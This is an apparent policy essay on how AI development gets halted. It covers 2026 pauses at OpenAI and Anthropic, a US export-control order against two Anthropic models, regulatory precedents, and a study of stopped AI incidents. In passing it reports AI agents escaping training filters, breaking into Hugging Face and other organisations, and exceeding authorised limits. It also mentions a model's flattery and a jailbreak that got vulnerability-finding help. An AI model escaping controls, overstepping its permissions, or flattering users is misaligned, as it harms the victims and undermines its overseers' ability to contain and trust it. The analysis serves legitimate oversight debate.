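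The clause became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, a first for one of its models. On 3 September it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking ability.

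OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" lasts only until it has specified the safeguards, so OpenAI did not necessarily break its own rule. OpenAI both writes the specification and decides whether Astra meets it. If the safeguards are ready on the day it announces the classification, development does not have to stop.

OpenAI also chooses when to make the announcement. It had suspected since early August that Astra was at the Critical level, and it held back some training in the meantime. The dates are consistent with OpenAI halting first and classifying the model afterwards, or with it delaying the classification until the label no longer had any consequences.

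More worryingly, the clause is about development, but the best-known safeguards seem to address a different danger. Refusing customers' hacking requests protects the public from misuse, but it does nothing about a model that escapes during training. On 20 September, 17 days after the release began, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. This suggests that OpenAI's controls on training still had gaps when it decided that the Critical standard had been met, though it doesn't show that releasing Astra harmed anyone.

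Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack. A useful change would be to specify how long development must stop, or who besides OpenAI must agree that the safeguards are adequate.

### What OpenAI stopped

On 18 August, about a month after it discovered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release, while its products stayed on sale. The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned stayed on hold longer. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it placed Astra at the Critical level.

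The September pause was much wider. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Press Trust of India attributes the decision to that escape, while Associated Press links it to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Both may have contributed. Work that gave models no access to other software could apparently continue, and OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn models it had already released. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

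OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to this pause, but it is very unlikely to still be in full effect. Gray Swan's safety tracker includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model OpenAI had released in September, and outsiders probably couldn't have tested it if OpenAI were still refusing to run its best models with tools. These results don't show when training resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of the work on GPT-6.2 before the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts OpenAI's slowdown this autumn at roughly six weeks, but gives no source.

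OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September. The model had been due out in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. KTVU says OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Customers kept the older GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI moved on to version 6.2.

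OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 looks better than the one it made about GPT-4o in 2025, when it overruled its testers because users liked the new version. The warning about GPT-6.1 was more definite, and the company had learned how damaging an escape could be. Another escape so soon after the Hugging Face incident might have hurt it far more than a late product. The decision was still careful, but one shouldn't expect the same caution from a company that has never had a public disaster.

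### What Anthropic stopped

In its longest delay, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, from February to June 2026, before most of the incidents. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic kept selling its other models. The restriction also depended on security, and an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

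The next stops were narrower and allowed safer training to continue. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks and the software that scores them. The cybersecurity tests were an obvious thing to stop because Anthropic's models had already broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

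Amodei's essay then disclosed two restraints on finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The company had also limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This second restraint deserves more attention than it got, because the company gets little public credit for delaying internal deployment and its own researchers lose the new model's help.

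He did not say which releases Anthropic had held back, or for how long. Scripps News reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and to Fable, its other top model. According to Tech Trenches, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. So the hold must have begun after 9 November or covered only models more capable than these. Either way, Anthropic was still selling new products in the weeks before it sold shares to the public.

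### The delayed pretraining run

Anthropic's most publicised decision was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The model does not exist yet, though some headlines, including Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the delay as a paused release. The hold on releasing finished models is a separate measure.

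Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If true, the delay was unusual, since OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's own measures in August all followed escapes or break-ins.

Anthropic first disclosed a training delay to investors, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, dated 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company said it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft, and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the delay to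 investors as a risk and to everyone else as safety leadership. The two descriptions are compatible, because a precaution can be both expensive and responsible.

The prospectus also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a negligence case, this warning would make it hard for Anthropic to claim that it had not foreseen the problem. The court would then have to decide whether the company's precautions were adequate.

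Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research has continued during the delay. Anthropic is reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data, and has begun requiring its most sensitive training and inference to run on groups of computers that few people can use. Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from teams that build and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

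The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret by itself, since some of the issues may have been trivial and nobody knows how many serious ones remain. The transfers are better evidence that the company is making a real sacrifice, because the people it has moved can't also be making its models more capable.

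Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less impressive next to the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos. The cost in computing power is also hard to estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. If the payments were spread evenly, six weeks of computing would cost between $5 billion and $7 billion. But Anthropic can still use those computers to serve customers or train its existing models while one training run is delayed, so the delay probably costs a small part of that.

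The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WSOC-TV. Tech Trenches, which argues that the delay cost nothing, acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day and that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

Even if investors had objected, they probably could not have forced Anthropic to hurry. According to thezvi, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. The founders can therefore accept a costly delay, or end one early, even if most other shareholders object.

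### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a short wait between generations of models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then build their own successors. Amodei says models can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon.

The wait applies to any model that "advances the frontier", according to the rule quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For 14 days after it finishes training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. During that time, Anthropic may use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use. It can still use older models for any work.

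METR's recent review of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much this slows the company. According to Tech Trenches' summary, Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and the company's own use of AI probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic used no AI for the 14 days, it would progress at 1.2 times its old speed instead of twice, and would lose a little under six days of progress with each new model. If its speed has tripled, the top of METR's range, the loss would be seven or eight days. Anthropic actually loses only the help of its newest model, so the delay is probably shorter.

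The wait probably helps more by giving researchers time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI noticed within days of launch. Two weeks might be enough to catch a fault like that, but a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would be much harder to detect in that time.

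Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has said it may lengthen its own wait over time. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. The shorter wait may simply be a cautious way to begin an experiment, but Anthropic would have learned more about the effects of a 60-day wait by trying one.

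The exemption for safety research is also a problem because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. If researchers use the new model to design training tasks that later models can't cheat on, those models will be more honest and also better at the tasks. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. An outside evaluator could judge doubtful cases, as Amodei suggests, but he does not say that anyone will check what the company does with a new model during the 14 days.

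### Checking a pause from outside

These accounts come largely from the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case Anthropic would lose nothing by the delay, but to the public it would look the same as one that set the company back.

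Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay. A company can get into serious legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The staff transfers would be an elaborate way to support a lie. Another commenter, replying to the first, argued that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. But Anthropic could still have exaggerated. A company could honestly say that it had postponed a run from November to January, even if other problems would have delayed it until December anyway.

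The companies' best answer is to give outsiders access. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" as evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. An evaluator who could see the records of what each group of computers was doing could quite easily check whether a large pretraining run had begun, and could also compare the November date with plans written before the delay. METR was working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including when the prospectus disclosed the delay, but it was studying the speed of AI development.

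Thezvi doubts that the evaluators will see enough. He thinks letting them in was an excellent commitment, but that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic removed from METR's published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Companies have good reason to protect some secrets, including security details that would help thieves, but the start date of a training run is not a design secret and would be of little use to a thief.

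Verifying that a company had paused would not show whether it should have started again. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was "confident" in its safeguards, and Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not "satisfied" with its progress by January. Both companies lose money and fall behind competitors while they wait, so their confidence is poor evidence to anyone else that resuming is safe. Neither condition specifies what result would count as failure. Anthropic admitted in August that it could not keep out the best government hackers, and it could have started there by naming the level of protection it wanted before the run began.

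Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He argues for legislation because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The argument is sound, but until the legislation exists, it also applies to his own company's pauses.

### What employees can do

Employees know more about these projects than any outsider, and some can stop a dangerous task by declining to do it. The law gives them limited protection, since most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids companies from punishing employees who refuse to break the law, but a careless test may be legal. Refusal is most effective when the people who refuse are hard to replace, as experienced AI researchers usually are, or when several refuse together.

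Reporting a concern is safer because California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn their managers, the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

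The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in someone else's project may not qualify. It also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o could not have shown a danger on that scale. For less extreme dangers, much depends on whether managers listen, as OpenAI's evidently did when researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra.

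Employees who fail to persuade their company sometimes go public, usually after resigning. In late November Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, former employee Jacob Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

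It is hard to tell how much the November protest achieved. It can't have caused the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had disclosed in October. It is more likely to have influenced the 14-day wait, which Anthropic announced 11 days after the protest and which addresses the protesters' main complaint, though much more weakly than they wanted. But researchers at the company may have been making the same argument in private for months.

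SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a warning to a newspaper, and a former employee who reveals confidential information may be sued. An employee who stays can keep watching and may persuade colleagues, but can say much less in public.

Employees are also the people most likely to notice if a company secretly ends a pause. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and a large pretraining run is difficult to hide from those who maintain the computers. But to protect its model weights, the company is moving its most sensitive work to machines that few of its staff can use. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it also reduces the number of people who could tell the public that a run had begun.

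## Who outside the company can order a stop, and how have such orders worked?

No American official has a general power to halt an AI project because its developer was careless. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed the rules as of early October and found no American law written for AI that lets a public authority stop a running system. Courts and agencies can still stop a project, but only with powers that legislators created for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers from dishonest companies.

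### Powers over AI developers

The table compares the main powers in the autumn of 2026.

| Power | Proof of fault? | Proof of danger? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction from a US federal court | A probable breach of some law, which may be negligence | Yes, irreparable harm must be likely | Any stage in principle, but rarely pretraining |
| European Commission request under Article 93 | No | Not expressly | Availability on the European market |
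| Model-deletion order from the FTC | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Only for some claims | Finished models and their future use |
| Frontier AI laws of California and New York | No power to halt | No power to halt | Nothing directly |
| Export-control order from the US Commerce Department | No | None in public | Access by foreign nationals, including staff |

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before the trial, which may be years away. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that anyone asking for one must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training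 because it could injure whales. The Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and it lifted the restrictions in dispute, mainly because the Navy needed realistic training.

On 12 July 2026, Hugging Face did not know that the agents on its servers were OpenAI's, so it did not know whom to sue. If it had known and had asked a federal judge to halt the test, it would have had a strong case. The agents were already copying private data, which could not be undone, and a halt would have delayed OpenAI's research by only a few days.

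Stopping a pretraining run would be much harder, because a plaintiff could seldom show that an unfinished model was likely to hurt them in particular. Federal rules also normally require a private plaintiff to put up security for the losses a mistaken injunction would cause, and few people could cover the cost of an idle data centre.

A plaintiff can seek an injunction without alleging negligence. California is suing OpenAI on other claims and is seeking an injunction as well as penalties. State courts apply their own tests for granting one, which can be easier for a public official to meet than for a private person.

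Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can use its powers over general-purpose models, including the power to withdraw one from the European market, without first going to a judge. It may do so where "necessary and appropriate", and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but in practice it would want good evidence of danger, because the developer could challenge an excessive demand in court. The withdrawal power applies only to the European market, so the Commission cannot use it to stop a pretraining run.

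The Act also provides for a stop button or something similar in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Perez points out, it gives the button to the people who operate the system, not to any public authority.

The FTC has gone further and made companies destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had trained a face-recognition model on its customers' photographs without proper consent. The FTC's 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric data. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept the model trained on them.

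The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to negligence. The FTC accused it of using face recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, so that staff followed or accused innocent customers. A 2024 order gave the company 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and barred it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC's test for an unfair practice is fairly similar to Hand's formula. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

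Both companies settled, so neither case shows whether a judge would order deletion if a developer fought it. The remedy also comes only after a training run has finished, and it is hard to enforce. The FTC relied on sworn statements from each company, and an outsider cannot readily confirm that nobody kept a copy of the weights. A company would be much more tempted to secretly keep a model that cost billions of dollars to train than a photo app's face recogniser.

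State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A state can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to report, but neither law lets an official switch the model off. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down a model and its training, but the governor vetoed it.

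Other state laws are narrower still. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. All of them require the operator to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires it to end the conversation. Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a licensee alters an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

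State officials who want to stop a careless developer must therefore sue, as California has done, or find a permit to suspend.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to an Axios report relayed in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the Trump administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

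At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The government cited national security. It has not published the letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). The fear came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing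 how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that nobody had shown it a harmful result, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It added that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so withdrawing models for flaws this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if every developer were held to that standard. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open process set out in a statute.

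The most important objection was that the order removed very little danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model the next day. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test because most of the models were on public sale. The government has published nothing rebutting it, although officials may have had secret evidence or worried about what the next jailbreak would release.

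The legal basis was also unusual. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. According to Just Security, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain activities, and the department has often done so with computer chips bound for China. But according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, one of the rules the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order also covered a schoolteacher in Toronto.

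In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. The department did not need outside approval before issuing the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

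The formal terms covered much more than that repair. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The terms cover Anthropic's conduct, and none sets a test that Fable 5 had to pass.

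The order took the model out of use quickly and effectively. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too, though the order did not forbid the company to train anything. Because the order came without published reasons, outsiders can hardly assess its judgment about risk or tell whether it reflected a real security concern or a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month as the order, which suggests that its worries went beyond one company.

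Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies and a standard process for judging such risks. The case supports his argument, since a rule that sorted users by nationality switched off two models worldwide for 18 days, and a better filter ended the dispute.

### Cruise's driverless permits

California could stop Cruise's driverless taxis without going to court because the company needed a permit to run them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

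Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. By the department's account, the company played them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

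Cruise replied that it had shown the officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. The firm did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Even by this more favorable account, staff at the meeting who knew the car had dragged an injured woman along a street relied on the video to show it and did not tell the officials. Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the national road-safety regulator, and paid a $500,000 fine.

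The DMV based the suspension on both danger and fault. The danger alone would have justified keeping the cars off the road until Cruise fixed the software. The misrepresentation was a further reason, because the DMV relied on the company's own cameras and reports to judge whether the cars were safe. An AI regulator would depend on the developer in the same way, because the developer holds the logs.

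The order covered driverless testing as well as commercial service, but Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver on board. The department set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. It never resumed driverless service in California, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors blamed the time and money the business would need and growing competition, so the suspension was at most one of several causes.

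Regulators don't always take a dangerous car off the road. Perez contrasts Cruise with the recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023. All of the cars stayed in use, and Tesla carried out the recall through a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers.

California has no equivalent power over frontier models, because no developer needs its permission to train or release one.

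### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a milder measure, ordering airlines to add instructions for pilots on what to do if the flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down. An internal FAA analysis that December, which a House committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

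The second Boeing 737 MAX crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March, the last of the major regulators to act. Its order took effect immediately and let aircraft already in the air fly only to their next planned landing. The FAA acted on early evidence that the two flights had behaved alike, long before investigators established the cause of the second crash.

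The three-day delay seems to have hurt nobody, but grounding the planes during the five months between the crashes would have prevented 157 deaths. Given what the flood experiment showed about hindsight, it would be easy to judge the FAA too harshly. After one crash, officials could reasonably have hoped that better instructions would be enough. But the FAA made its own estimate in December, before the second crash, so that estimate did not rely on hindsight.

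The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and ended once the FAA had specified the changes needed to make the aircraft safe. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, airlines had to install software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight. Pilots also needed new training. The FAA did not set a return date in advance or make the return depend on the accident investigation ending. In 2013, it had similarly grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures and let it fly again once airlines had modified the battery system.

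Every 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, so evidence from two aircraft applied to hundreds. Copies of an AI model are alike in the same way, so a regulator who finds a dangerous fault in one has good reason to restrict them all.

AI models are harder to repair than the 737 MAX was. Engineers could trace the aircraft's behaviour to a particular program and sensor, change them, and test the result. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model's weights usually can't locate the faulty part. Anthropic's new filter stopped one jailbreak, but neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could show that there wasn't another.

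### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

An order that covers a whole industry is harder to defend than one that covers a single design. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The US Department of the Interior responded with a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the rigs, and other firms sued Interior Secretary Ken Salazar.

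In June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the ban with a preliminary injunction. He called the ban a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every other deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

The judge's objection had some merit, since different companies owned and ran the rigs, and some were surely more careful than others. But nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon had exploded, so they couldn't tell which other rigs had the same weakness. It is reasonable to halt work briefly while investigating such a question. The department's mistake was explaining so poorly why the halt had to cover every deepwater rig and last six months.

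The injunction did little to restart drilling. In July 2010 the department replaced the first moratorium with a second that had much the same effect but depended on the type of equipment on a rig instead of the depth of the water. It lifted the second moratorium that October. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because the injunction had forbidden only the first moratorium.

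The halt still cost a good deal. Rigs left the Gulf for other countries, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites a study that estimated losses of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and reported that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. In September 2010, the federal government estimated 8,000 to 12,000 job losses, most of them temporary. Any estimate of the halt's effect is uncertain because the spill itself frightened investors and the government was tightening its safety rules at the same time.

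The case shows what evidence a US agency would need to halt several AI developers at once. The Hugging Face attack alone would be a poor reason to stop Google. Evidence that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all escaped from tests would be a much better one, especially if the agency explained which weakness the developers' sandboxes shared and exempted any developer that could show it had fixed that weakness.

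### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. About 80% of the remaining incidents (972 of 1,213) involved no stop of any kind.

Courts and agencies were responsible for fewer than half of the 241 stops.

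| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Official orders therefore ended about 8% of the incidents, but the study does not show that officials should have stopped the rest. In many entries, such as those about a single faked video, the harm was over before anyone could act. The database also depends on public reports, which are less likely to cover a system that somebody quietly switched off in time.

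Perez assessed whether a stop would have been possible in the incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody had the means and the authority to stop the system but did not use them. Perez classed another 506 as legal gaps, meaning that the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and the remaining 126 as technical gaps.

The pattern reverses for agents, which Perez defines to include self-driving vehicles and robots as well as software. Nobody could stop 35 of the agents, in 30 cases because there was no technical means of doing so. Only six of those 30 were software, and the data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they offer very little evidence about the kind of agent that worries people most now.

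Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read every incident and answered the same questions without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, if anything, and in about 60% on whether a stop would have been possible. Those figures overstate their agreement, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the hard cases himself.

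The models can also be wrong when they agree. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well misread an incident in the same way.

Some of the study's categories are also hard to apply consistently. The study counts Uber's suspension of its road tests after Elaine Herzberg's death as a stop. It does not count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots a few days after one ran into a small child, because the harm was already complete. It is hard to see why the two cases should be treated differently. The split between legal and technical gaps is also questionable. One of the study's rules classified harms from faked images and videos on platforms as legal, but Perez acknowledges that someone else might call many of them technical.

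The finding that most reported incidents ended without a stop is fairly reliable, but the more detailed percentages are much less so. The main finding held when Perez looked only at incidents on which both models agreed, and deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise the share that ended without a stop to 86%.

In a separate part of the study, Perez read forty documents that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. They were the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

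Thirteen of the forty laws are American state chatbot laws so similar that they could be counted as one, which would change the proportion to seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws about particular activities, such as driving, and general powers, such as export controls. All four orders described above came from laws outside the forty, so the survey measures how little new AI law provides for stopping, not how much power governments have.

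Laws in South Korea and Vietnam give government agencies direct power to stop an AI system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the operator must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Vietnamese agencies can require the temporary suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Both powers depend on danger or harm rather than proof of negligence. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and no institution exists to carry it out.

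The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but it had not become law when Perez finished his survey.

An official with clear legal power to order a stop may still be unable to stop an AI agent, because several companies usually run different parts of it. The developer runs the model, a customer may run the program that sends the model its tasks, and both may rent their computers from someone else. If the official orders the developer to switch off the model, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the official orders the customer to shut down the program, someone can start it again on another machine. Neither order would recall an email or payment the agent had already sent.

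## Why stop a careless developer rather than fine or sue it?

Most negligent companies pay a fine or compensate the people they hurt, then carry on, perhaps a little more carefully. Halting a project deprives customers of a product, and officials have few powers to order a halt, so anyone who wants an AI project halted should be able to explain why a fine or damages would not be enough.

### Harm that money cannot repair

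Damages work best when the victim is alive to receive them and the developer can afford to pay. If a model deletes a shop's records, the developer can pay to restore them. But no payment would bring back people who died in an epidemic that a model helped someone start, and if enough people died, the developer could not afford to compensate their families.

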